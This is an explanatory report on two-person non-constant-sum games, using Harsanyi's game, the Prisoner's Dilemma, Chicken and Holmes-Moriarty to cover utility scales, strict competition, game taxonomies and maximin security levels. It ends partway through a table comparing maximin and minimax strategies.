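# Two-person non-constant-sum games as models of adversarial decisions: how payoffs determine the best strategy

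## What is a two-person non-constant-sum game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its smallest model is the two-person game, which lists the actions available to each player and gives two payoffs for every pair of actions. The payoffs are numbers that express how much each player values the outcome. If the two payoffs add up to the same total whatever the players do, the game is constant-sum, and every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Chess is constant-sum when a win is scored as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as one half for each player. In a non-constant-sum game, the total differs from one outcome to another.

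Most real conflicts look more like non-constant-sum games. Two firms that fight over a market can ruin each other in a price war, and an army that drives off its enemy has still lost soldiers. The two sides are opponents, but some outcomes are bad for both of them, so much of the reasoning that works for chess no longer applies.

*Two-person Non-constant Sum Games* (Rapoport, 1998), a textbook chapter, approaches the subject through the problem of a person who chooses alone. If that person knows for certain where each alternative leads, they only have to find the one whose outcome has the highest utility. With an opponent, they can no longer choose this way, because the outcome of each action also depends on what the opponent does at the same time.

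### The payoff table

A game with two players and a few actions each can be written as a small table. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

This report calls the game Harsanyi's game, after the economist John Harsanyi, who discussed it in 1964. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests...* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) also discusses it. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 and 2 in the top row and 5 and 2 in the bottom row. The game is non-constant-sum because these totals differ.

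It is also recognisably a conflict. Row does better by matching Column's action (3 beats 1 if Column plays x, and 2 beats 0 if Column plays y), while Column does better by avoiding a match. Row is like a searcher and Column like a hider. But their interests partly align, since both players prefer the cell (1, 4) to (0, 2), and both prefer (3, 1) to (2, 0).

The players choose simultaneously. As Holzman explains in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, this allows one player to move first, provided that the other does not learn of the move before choosing. The players may talk beforehand but cannot make binding agreements. Both know the whole payoff table, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Of these assumptions, the last is the least likely to hold in real conflicts.

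A table can also represent a game with several moves. In such a game, a strategy is a complete plan that says what the player will do in every situation they might face, and each row or column can stand for one strategy. Holzman gives a small example in which the second player may face either of two situations, with three possible replies in one and two in the other. That player has six strategies, one for each combination of replies. Chess could also be represented this way, but the table would be too large for anyone to write down. In Harsanyi's game each player moves once, so a strategy is a single action.

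Non-constant-sum games are all those that are not constant-sum, and they vary widely in how much the players' interests conflict. In Holzman's example, two drivers heading towards each other on a two-way road both get 1 if they keep to the same side and both get 0 if they do not, so their interests coincide completely. Harsanyi's game is much closer to chess, where the players' interests are completely opposed.

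### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

A searcher who always looks in the same place is easy to avoid, so players in the model can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a fixed probability to each action, such as 1/2 to x and 1/2 to y. A pure strategy is the special case that assigns probability 1 to one action.

The players run their lotteries independently, which limits the distributions of outcomes they can produce. For example, no pair of mixed strategies in Harsanyi's game yields (3, 1) half the time and (2, 0) the other half. That would require both players to switch between x and y together, which they cannot do when each randomizes separately.

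We can calculate the expected payoffs from a pair of mixed strategies by splitting the table into two matrices. Matrix A, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), holds Row's payoffs, and matrix B, with rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), holds Column's. In the notation of Baez's course notes *Game Theory (Part 15)*, Row's expected payoff is p·Aq and Column's is p·Bq, where p = (p₁, p₂) lists Row's probabilities of playing x and y, and q = (q₁, q₂) lists Column's probabilities. Textbooks often write these payoffs as x′Ay and x′By, where x and y are the lists of probabilities, but here x and y already name actions.

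Suppose Row plays x half the time and Column plays x a quarter of the time. The product Aq gives the worth of each of Row's actions against Column's mix:

- x brings 3 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4 = 3/4
- y brings 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 7/4

Row plays each strategy half the time, so Row's expected payoff is the average of the two strategies' expected payoffs, 5/4. We calculate Column's payoffs from B in the same way. Against Row's mix, Column's expected payoff is 1 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/2 = 5/2 from x and 2 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1 from y. Column plays x a quarter of the time and y the rest, so Column's overall expected payoff is 1/4 × 5/2 + 3/4 × 1 = 11/8.

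People do sometimes choose their actions at random, but the model does not depend on it. In the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) offers a second interpretation, in which the players are drawn at random from two large populations, one for each role. If half the people who might be Row always play x and the other half always play y, Column faces the same odds as against a single Row who tosses a coin to choose between them.

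### Best responses and dominance

Both players in the last example could have done better. When Column plays x a quarter of the time, Row's expected payoff is 7/4 from y and only 3/4 from x, so Row should always play y instead of flipping a coin. Playing y is Row's best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent.

If Column plays x with probability q₁, Row's expected payoff is 3q₁ from x and q₁ + 2(1 − q₁) = 2 − q₁ from y. Row should therefore play x if q₁ is above 1/2 and y if it is below. If Row plays x with probability p₁, Column's expected payoff is p₁ + 4(1 − p₁) = 4 − 3p₁ from x and 2p₁ from y. Column should therefore play x until Row plays x more than four times in five. Although Column wants to avoid a match, x is often the better choice even when Row usually plays x, because the payoff of 4 in the bottom-left cell is large enough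 that a chance of just over one in five of getting it makes x better than y.

If Column plays x exactly half the time, both of Row's actions are worth 3/2, and so is every mixture of them. In any game, the payoff to a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs to the actions in it, so it cannot exceed the largest of those payoffs. It follows that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response, a fact that Nash (1951) built on in *Non-Cooperative Games*. Randomising therefore never earns a player more than the best single action against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, so the reason to randomise must be how the opponent would act if the player did not.

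One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A player with a strategy that dominates all the others can choose it without considering the opponent. Nash pointed out that it is enough to check for dominance against the opponent's pure strategies. In Harsanyi's game, neither player has a dominant strategy. For Row, x yields 2 more than y in the left column and 2 less in the right. For Column, y yields 1 more than x in the top row and 4 less in the bottom.

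The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with a dominant strategy. Two suspects can each keep silent or confess. If both keep silent, each gets 2, and if both confess, each gets 1. If only one confesses, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Confessing dominates because it gives a suspect 3 instead of 2 if the other keeps silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses. Each suspect therefore knows what to do without guessing the other's plans, even though both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In Harsanyi's game, neither Row nor Column has a dominant strategy, so each one's best choice depends on what the other will do.

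### Where the model came from

Parts of the theory are old. In 1838, Cournot analysed two competing firms that respond to each other. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, an article on the work of Harsanyi, Nash and Selten, reports that he computed what economists would now call a Nash equilibrium. Osborne credits the modern notion of a mixed strategy to Émile Borel, in papers from 1921 onwards.

In 1928, John von Neumann proved the first major theorem of game theory, which concerns two-person zero-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to zero. In every finite game of this kind, one player can guarantee winning at least a certain amount on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that amount on average. A strategy that secures this guarantee is also a best reply to an opponent who plays just as cautiously. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this theorem the foundation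 of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Their theory was much less useful for games with more than two players or with payoffs that did not cancel out. In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, Harsanyi (1966) complained that it gave no determinate solution for two-person variable-sum games, meaning no single pair of payoffs that rational players should expect.

John Nash's concept of equilibrium applies to both kinds of game. In a two-person game, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and in zero-sum games the concept coincides with von Neumann's solution. His two-page note *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) covered games with any finite number of players, and a longer paper in 1951 developed the theory for players who act independently, without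 coalitions. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's survey *Games and Decisions* (1957) then brought the subject to social scientists and discussed two-person non-zero-sum games at length, as Rapoport's textbook later did.

### What the payoff numbers measure

All the calculations above multiply payoffs by probabilities and add the results, which is valid only if the payoffs are more than a ranking. Suppose a player prefers outcome a to b and b to c. As Osborne notes, this ranking alone doesn't determine whether the player would choose b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Some people with this ranking would choose b, and others the coin toss.

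Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. A payoff is one of these numbers.

We can measure Row's payoffs by offering Row lotteries. In Harsanyi's game, Row's best outcome is worth 3 and Row's worst is worth 0. We offer Row a choice between the outcome (2, 0) for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and vary the odds until Row is indifferent. If that happens at a two-thirds chance of the best outcome, the certain outcome is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2. Similarly, the 1 in the bottom-left cell means that Row is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a one-third chance of the best outcome.

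So two payoff tables can have the same ranking of outcomes and still be different games. Osborne compares the prisoner's dilemma above with a version in which mutual silence is worth 3 to each suspect, confessing alone is worth 4, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Each suspect ranks the outcomes the same way in both versions. But in the first, a suspect is indifferent between mutual silence and a coin toss between confessing alone and confessing together, since both options are worth 2 (for the toss, (3 + 1)/2). In the second, the suspect prefers mutual silence, which is worth 3, to the toss, which is worth 2.5.

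Payoffs measure how much a player values each outcome, not how much money the player receives. Somebody who dislikes risk may value the first thousand dollars far more than the second. Payoffs also include motives that have nothing to do with gain. If Row enjoys or hates seeing Column suffer, Row's payoffs already take that into account.

Osborne states that when there are at least three outcomes, two sets of payoffs u and v express the same preferences among lotteries if and only if u = η + θv for some number η and some positive number θ. We can therefore multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but any other change would alter the preferences. For example, multiplying Row's payoffs in Harsanyi's game by 10 and adding 5 gives 35 and 5 in the top row and 15 and 25 in the bottom. Row's two actions are still equally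 good when Column plays x exactly half the time.

Other transformations can change a player's preferences between lotteries, even if they keep the payoffs in the same order. Suppose $0, $1 and $5 are worth 0, 1 and 4 to a player. An even chance of $0 or $5 is then worth 2, so the player prefers it to a lottery with a three-quarters chance of $1 and a one-quarter chance of $5, which is worth 1.75. Taking square roots changes the payoffs to 0, 1 and 2. The first lottery is then worth 1 and the second 1.25, so the player now prefers the second.

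It is unclear whether people have preferences of this kind. In an example by Maurice Allais, a person first chooses between $2 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $2 million and a 10% chance of $10 million. Many people take the sure $2 million in the first and the chance of $10 million in the second. No payoff scale is consistent with both choices, because the pairs differ only in an 89% chance of $2 million, which both options in the first pair include and both options in the second replace with nothing. Osborne calls this evidence suggestive at a minimum, but the millions are hypothetical, and few such violations appear in experiments with affordable stakes. Most work in game theory still assumes preferences of this kind.

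### Why the sum of two payoffs means nothing by itself

Each player's payoff scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. The players' choices among lotteries don't determine how many of Row's units equal one of Column's, so we can't say that a 4 for Column is more than a 3 for Row. Nash remarked that it would be needlessly restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable.

The totals computed earlier for Harsanyi's game therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of scale for the payoffs. The largest total was 5, in the cell (1, 4). If Row's payoffs are multiplied by 10, the totals become 31 and 2 in the top row and 14 and 20 in the bottom row, so the largest total is now in the top-left cell. Anyone who judged (1, 4) the best outcome for the pair by its sum would have to change their mind, even though neither player's preferences have changed.

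The same goes for differences between payoffs. A player who wants to beat the other might look at Row's payoff minus Column's, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven observe that this turns every two-person game into a zero-sum one. But the subtraction assumes a common unit, and it gives the players new preferences, which makes a new game. In the original game, a player has no reason to keep the other's payoff down, as Runestone Academy's *Introduction to Two-Player Non-Zero-Sum Games* explains.

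A game can be non-constant-sum and still be a pure conflict, because the total depends on the scale used for each player's payoffs. Baez works through a zero-sum game with pennies in which the payoffs are (10, −10) when both coins show heads, (20, −20) when both show tails, and (−10, 10) when they differ. If we halve the second player's payoffs, the totals become 5, 10 and −5, so the game is no longer constant-sum, but both players have the same preferences and should play exactly as before. Harsanyi's game is not a pure conflict, because both players prefer (1, 4) to (0, 2). Shifting and stretching the payoffs never reverse a player's preference, so the first of these cells has the larger total on any scales.

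## When is a conflict not a constant-sum game?

Baez's penny game remained a pure conflict even when one player's payoffs were halved, so we have to look at opponents' preferences, not just at whether their total payoff varies between outcomes, to tell whether they have anything in common.

A game is strictly competitive if the players have opposite preferences over pairs of mixed strategies as well as over single cells of the payoff matrix. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou state the condition in terms of expected payoffs. If both players change their mixed strategies, either neither expected payoff changes, or one rises and the other falls.

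Every game that meets this condition is a zero-sum game after rescaling. If a is Row's payoff in a cell and b is Column's, then b = −λa + μ for some positive number λ and some number μ that are the same in every cell. Subtracting μ from Column's payoffs and dividing by λ turns b into −a, so the two payoffs sum to zero in every cell. In the halved penny game, λ is 1/2 and μ is 0.

This gives a simple test. Put each player's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, by subtracting the player's lowest payoff from each one and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The game is strictly competitive exactly when the two rescaled payoffs add up to 1 in every cell. The test needs only the highest and lowest payoffs and one pass through the table, so, as *General Matching Games* (2025) points out, the work grows only in proportion to the number of cells. Harsanyi's game fails it:

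| Cell | Row, rescaled | Column, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 2, 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

### Opposed rankings are not enough

It is tempting to skip the arithmetic and just check that the players rank the cells in opposite orders. In this game they do:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Row B** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |

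Row ranks the cells (4, 0), (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4) from best to worst, and Column ranks them in reverse, so no cell is better for both players than another. But if Row plays A while Column plays left with probability 0.49 and right with probability 0.51, Row's expected payoff is 4 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.51 = 2.98, and Column's is 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. Both players would rather have (3, 2) for certain.

The rankings don't show how strongly each player prefers one cell to another. Row is indifferent between (3, 2) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (2, 3). Column prefers (3, 2), because a payoff of 2 is better than the even chance's expected payoff of 1.5. If Column's payoffs were 4/3 instead of 2 and 8/3 instead of 3, Column would be indifferent too, and the game would be a pure conflict.

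The shared interest in this example is slight. It doesn't affect play, because Row does better with A whatever Column does, and Column does better by choosing right whatever Row does. But because of this shared interest, no rescaling of the payoffs can make the game zero-sum.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already made the general point in a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If we plot each cell as a point, with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, opposed rankings mean only that the points slope downward. In a pure conflict where players may randomise, the points must also lie on a straight line. Here (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 4) lie on one line, but (4, 0) does not. Rescaling the payoffs can tilt or shift a line but can't bend it, so no rescaling would put all four points on the same line.

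If a game has only two possible outcomes and the players rank them in opposite order, it can be treated as constant-sum, because two points always lie on a line. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) distinguishes such win-or-lose games from chess-like games, which can also end in a draw. Whether a chess-like game is constant-sum depends on how much each player values a draw, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If each player values a draw as highly as a 70% chance of winning, both would rather agree to a draw than play on with even chances, so chess between them is not constant-sum. If a champion who keeps the title after a draw values the draw at 0.9 and the challenger values it at 0.1, their payoffs still total 1 and the game is constant-sum.

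Measuring payoffs in money causes a similar confusion. When two people bet $100 on a coin flip, one wins what the other loses, but if both dislike risk, both would rather not bet. Abram Demski's essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* gives this as a reason to be careful with the everyday use of “zero-sum”, in which theft and elections count as zero-sum because they only move money or power from one party to another.

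Authors also define strict competition differently. Adler and his coauthors note that Howard Raiffa defined it in 1953 for pure strategies only. *Stable Matching Games* (2020) applies the term to games that can be made zero-sum by transforming the payoffs with increasing functions, linear or not. The example above is strictly competitive in both senses. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) accordingly warn that a game whose players rank every pair of cells in opposite order may stop being adversarial once they can randomise.

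### Why the theorem holds

For half a century, game theorists used the theorem without a published proof. Luce and Raiffa relied on it in 1957 when they treated all strictly competitive games as zero-sum. Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a 1987 survey, writing that the payoffs sum to zero "for an appropriate choice of utility functions", but he did not define "appropriate" or outline a proof. Adler and colleagues found that some textbooks repeated the claim without proof and that other works treated strictly competitive games as a wider class than zero-sum games.

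The claim is easy to prove if the players have opposite preferences about every possible lottery over the cells. Row's payoffs with the signs reversed then describe Column's preferences. Since two payoff scales for the same preferences can differ only by a shift and a stretch, Column's payoffs must be −λa + μ. But players who randomise separately cannot produce every lottery. Strict competition requires opposite preferences only about the lotteries they can produce, so the theorem starts from a weaker assumption and is harder to prove.

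Adler and colleagues gave two proofs, one of which needs little more than averages. In that proof, they rescale Row's payoffs and Column's losses so that each run from 0 to 1, with a loss of 1 being Column's worst result. The aim is to show that the rescaled payoff and loss are equal in every cell.

1. Row's best cell must also be Column's worst. If it were not, a move from there to Column's worst cell would hurt Column without helping Row, which strict competition rules out. For the same reason, Row's worst cell is Column's best. The two numbers therefore agree in both of these cells.
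2. Suppose they disagree somewhere, and pick the cell where the gap between them is largest. Row's number there lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Let the players shift probability gradually from Row's worst cell to Row's best. Row's expected payoff climbs from 0 to 1 without jumps, so at some point it equals Row's payoff in the chosen cell. Row is then indifferent between the mixture and that cell. Column must be indifferent too, so the gap at the mixture is as large as the gap in the cell.
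4. The gap at the mixture is a weighted average of the gaps in the cells that the mixture uses. Row's best cell is one of them, and its gap is zero. The average must therefore be smaller than the largest gap, which contradicts step 3.

This proof covers games with finitely many actions. In 2023, Roberto Raimondo proved the theorem for games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, such as a price or a time to attack, and the payoffs vary continuously with the choices. Khan and colleagues then proved it for any two-person game in which players can mix their strategies and the payoff from a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs from the strategies in it.

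Their main proof returns to the easy argument. Peter Fishburn and Fred Roberts had shown in 1978 that preferences about separately randomised strategies also determine a player's payoffs up to a shift and a stretch. A second proof uses the finite theorem. Two strategy pairs that give Row different payoffs are enough to determine λ and μ. Adding any third pair creates a game with at most three strategies for each player. The theorem applies to that game, so the third pair must fit the same λ and μ.

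### Where shared interest comes from

If no rescaling makes a game zero-sum, some change of strategies would help one player without hurting the other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Two-person zero-sum game* notes that agreements are impossible in a pure conflict, because any change that helps one player hurts the other. It lists sports matches, parlour games and some military operations as conflicts that fit the zero-sum model.

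Schelling thought pure conflict was even rarer in international affairs. It would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war". In most conflicts, a side wins by doing well by its own values, which it can do even if the enemy does better. Schelling called games with both conflict and mutual dependence mixed-motive games, and complained that English has no good word for someone who is both a partner and an opponent.

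The idea that conflict and common interest can be parts of a single game was less obvious than it looks. In the preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister. Before reading the book, Strachey had known that enemies can have common interests, but had assumed that these could be separated from the conflict.

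The most familiar interest that opponents share is avoiding the damage from fighting. Suppose two countries claim a territory, and each values all of it at 10 and half of it at 5. If each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 2 whether it wins or loses, its expected payoff from war is 10/2 − 2 = 3, so both would do better to split the territory. Workers and their employer likewise both lose from a strike. Schelling observed that a successful strike is not one that ruins the employer, and may be one that never takes place.

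Checking on an opponent also takes time and money. When a tax office audits an honest taxpayer, the office pays for the inspector's time and the taxpayer loses a day finding receipts. Both would have preferred no audit, although they are opponents whenever the taxpayer is tempted to cheat.

Some conflicts could also end in a disaster that both sides fear. Schelling's example was two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver wants the other to back up, but neither wants a collision.

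Two pure conflicts can together create a shared interest. Suppose armies fight over a hill and a harbour. Row values the hill at 3 and the harbour at 1, while Column values the hill at 1 and the harbour at 3. A fight over either place alone is a pure conflict. But when both are at stake, each army gets 3 if Row takes the hill and Column the harbour, and each gets 1 if the reverse happens. Schelling noted that two simultaneous pure conflicts leave room for negotiation unless the players' payoffs trade off at the same rate in both. If Row valued both places twice as highly as Column did, the rates would match and the armies would have nothing to negotiate.

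Players may also have aims unrelated to the opponent. A fugitive wants to avoid capture but may also want to reach the coast. The pursuer cares only about the capture, so a capture at the coast is better for the fugitive than one elsewhere and no worse for the pursuer.

A shared interest does not always change what the players should do. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes a class of games that are not strictly competitive but have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

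### Three structures

When a player has two actions and no tied payoffs, there are four possibilities: the first action dominates, the second dominates, the player wants to match the opponent's action, or the player wants to mismatch it. Two players therefore give sixteen combinations, which *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) sorts into three classes. In twelve combinations, at least one player has a dominant action. In two, both players want to match or both want to mismatch. In the remaining two, one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. Each class contains a well-known model of conflict.

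The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to the class with dominant actions. With the payoffs from Osborne's second version, its table is:

| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row confesses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who confesses raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so if both confess, each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. The players' interests conflict over who confesses alone, but both want to avoid that loss. Two firms that can keep their prices high or undercut each other face the same problem if each earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does.

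In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither driving on nor swerving dominates, because each driver's best choice is the opposite of what they expect the other to do. But they disagree about who should swerve, since each wants it to be the other.

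The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) applies this structure to two countries disputing territory. Each can mobilise its army or refrain. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory without a war. If both refrain, they will probably agree to divide it. If both mobilise, they will probably fight, which is the worst outcome for each.

Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if each country would rather fight than be humiliated by giving way. The tables above differ only in the order of each player's two worst outcomes. A driver who gives way alone gets 1, and a driver in a crash gets 0. Swapping these payoffs turns the second table into the first, with "swerve" in place of "stay silent". Driving on is then the better action whatever the other driver does. An analyst therefore needs to know whether both sides dislike surrender more than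 war, not only that they dislike war.

The third structure is cyclic conflict, in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. Schelling illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. Moriarty wins by choosing the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wins by choosing a different one. With Moriarty as Row, the table is:

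| | Holmes gets off | Holmes stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty gets off** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Moriarty stays on** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one player would have done better with the other action, so best responses cycle around the table. This version is constant-sum. Now suppose Holmes gains an extra 1/2 from reaching the end of the line. The right-hand column becomes (0, 3/2) and (1, 1/2). Moriarty is indifferent about where to catch Holmes, but Holmes would rather be caught at the end of the line, so the game is no longer strictly competitive. Harsanyi's game has the same cycle, but the players' interests overlap more.

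The actions available to the two men on the trains don't determine which game they are playing, because the same actions can have different payoffs. Schelling considered two variations with the same actions. In the first, both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, so there is no conflict. In the second, both want to meet but each prefers a different station, which makes it a mixed-motive game.

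### The seventy-eight games

Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer listed all the two-by-two games in 1966, using only the players' rankings of the four cells and leaving out ties. Each player can rank the cells in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tables. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) explains that grouping tables that differ only in the order of their rows or columns leaves 144 games, and that also grouping games that differ only in which player is called Row leaves 78. Allowing ties raises the number to 726, including the simple version of the Holmes and Moriarty game. According to Austin Williams, giving each player a third action brings the number of games without ties to nearly two billion.

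The diagrams in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* (Bárány, Lee and Shubik, 1992) show exactly opposed rankings in only three of the 78 games, so only those three could be pure conflicts. In each of the other 75, there is some cell that both players prefer to another. The lottery example with rows A and B is one of the three, so even when rankings are exactly opposed, the payoffs are needed to tell whether a game is a pure conflict. Nine of the 78 games are cyclic, and only one of these has exactly opposed rankings. Harsanyi's game is among the other eight.

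Rapoport and Guyer also sorted the games into ten categories, according to what they called the natural outcome. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) sets out their procedure:

- A player with a dominant action takes it, and an opponent without one chooses the best response to it.
- If neither player has a dominant action, they go to the only cell that no other cell improves on for both, if there is just one such cell.
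- Otherwise, each player takes the action whose worst payoff is higher.

The natural outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual confession. The game has its own category because it is the only one of the 78 games whose single equilibrium in pure strategies is worse for both players than another cell. In Chicken, the procedure leads both drivers to swerve, since the worst payoff from swerving is 1 and the worst from driving on is 0. But either driver would do better by driving on while the other swerves, so Chicken belongs to a category of games whose natural outcome is not an equilibrium. The cyclic games form another category.

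If two players rank the outcomes in a four-cell table at random, the chance that their rankings are exactly opposed is 1 in 24. With nine cells, the chance is 1 in 362,880. These figures are a poor guide to how often such games occur in life. Bárány and colleagues caution that games with exactly opposed rankings may still matter a great deal, because applications of game theory often depend on special structure. A table for chess would have far more than nine cells, but the rules give one player a win exactly when the other loses.

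## What can a player guarantee against any opponent?

Two players can't predict each other's choices just from knowing how far their interests conflict. A cautious player can manage without a prediction by finding each strategy's worst result and choosing the strategy whose worst result is best. The highest expected payoff a player can guarantee this way, whatever the opponent does, is the player's security level. A strategy that guarantees it is called a maximin strategy because it maximises the minimum expected payoff.

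Here is Harsanyi's game again:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

If Row always plays x, the worst result is 0. If Row always plays y, it is 1. Row can guarantee more by mixing. If Row plays x with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p when Column plays x, and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p when Column plays y. As p grows, the first number rises and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. Both are then 3/2. If Column mixes, Row's expected payoff is a weighted average of these two equal numbers, so it is still 3/2. Row's security level is therefore 3/2.

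Column's calculation is similar. If Column plays x with probability q, Column expects q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q when Row plays x and 4q when Row plays y. These are equal at q = 2/5, which guarantees Column an expected payoff of 8/5.

The guarantee is for Row's average payoff. In a single play, Row's lottery may pick x while Column plays y, and Row gets 0. Row's expected payoff is at least 3/2 even if Column knows that Row plays x a quarter of the time. But if Column could see which action the lottery had picked, Column could answer x with y and y with x, and the most Row could guarantee would be 1, by always playing y.

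In every cell of the table, one player gets less than their security level, the average payoff they could have guaranteed. Column gets less than 8/5 in (3, 1) and (2, 0), and Row gets less than 3/2 in (0, 2) and (1, 4).

### The linear program

With two actions, Row only has to find where two lines cross. With more actions, the same problem becomes a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. For Row in Harsanyi's game, the program is to choose p₁, p₂ and v so as to maximise v, subject to:

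- 3p₁ + p₂ ≥ v (Row gets at least v if Column plays x)
- 2p₂ ≥ v (Row gets at least v if Column plays y)
- p₁ + p₂ = 1, with neither probability negative

The solution is p₁ = 1/4, p₂ = 3/4 and v = 3/2. In a bigger game, Row's program has another variable for each extra action of Row's and another constraint for each extra action of Column's. Column's mixed strategies need no constraints of their own, because a mixture can't bring Row's payoff below the lowest of the payoffs it averages. Column's program has the constraints q₁ + 2q₂ ≥ w and 4q₁ ≥ w. Each program contains only the payoffs of the player who solves it.

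Standard software solves such programs quickly, even for large tables. In *The Partial Conflict Game Analysis Without Communication in Excel*, Fox recommends them for finding security levels in a course at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where students have modelled Somali piracy and roadside bombs as games. Fox calls the strategies that guarantee these levels prudential.

*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) also derives a formula for two-by-two games. If Row's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, Row should play the top action with probability (d − c)/(a − b − c + d), which guarantees an expected payoff of (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). In Harsanyi's game, the probability is 1/4 and the guaranteed payoff is 6/4.

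The formula works only if neither action dominates the other and the probability comes out between 0 and 1. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, Row gets 100 or 40 from the top action and 60 or 50 from the bottom action, depending on whether Column plays left or right. The formula yields a probability of −1/5, so mixing doesn't help. Row's maximin strategy is to play the bottom action, which guarantees 50. Here Row can get more than the security level, since the bottom action yields 60 if Column plays left.

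### Von Neumann's theorem, used twice

Row can guarantee 3/2 but no more, because Column can hold Row to 3/2. If Column plays x with probability q, Row's best response yields the larger of 3q and 2 − q. The larger value is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 3/2.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that these two numbers always agree. For any finite payoff matrix A,

max over p of (min over q of p·Aq) = min over q of (max over p of p·Aq).

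The left side can't be larger than the right, since Row can't guarantee more than the amount to which Column can hold Row. By the theorem, the two sides are equal. Without mixed strategies, they often differ. In Harsanyi's game, Row can guarantee only 1 with a pure strategy, and Column can hold Row only to 2. Mixing raises the amount Row can guarantee and lowers the amount to which Column can hold Row, until the two are equal.

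The theorem is about zero-sum games, and Harsanyi's game isn't one. But Row's security level depends only on matrix A, so we can find it in an imaginary zero-sum game. In this game, Row has the payoffs in A, and the opponent has Column's actions and the negatives of Row's payoffs. A second imaginary game, built the same way from Column's matrix B, gives Column's security level.

A zero-sum game has a single value, but a non-constant-sum game has one for each player. The university lecture notes *MA3662 Lecture 9* write these values as v(A) and v(Bᵀ), where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, so that Column becomes the player who chooses a row. The notes call a pair of strategies individually rational if it gives each player at least their own value.

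### Protecting oneself and holding the other down

A player's minimax strategy keeps the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. Column's minimax strategy holds Row to 3/2. As the best-response calculation for this game showed, when Row plays x with probability p, Column expects 4 − 3p from x and 2p from y. These payoffs are equal at p = 4/5, so Row's minimax strategy is to play x with probability 4/5, which holds Column to 8/5.

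Maximin and minimax are easy to confuse because their names are so alike and because the theorem equates their values. But the equation pairs Row's maximin strategy with Column's minimax strategy. It doesn't imply that Row's own maximin and minimax strategies are the same, and in Harsanyi's game they are far apart:

| Strategy | Probability of x | Own guaranteed payoff | Most the opponent can get |
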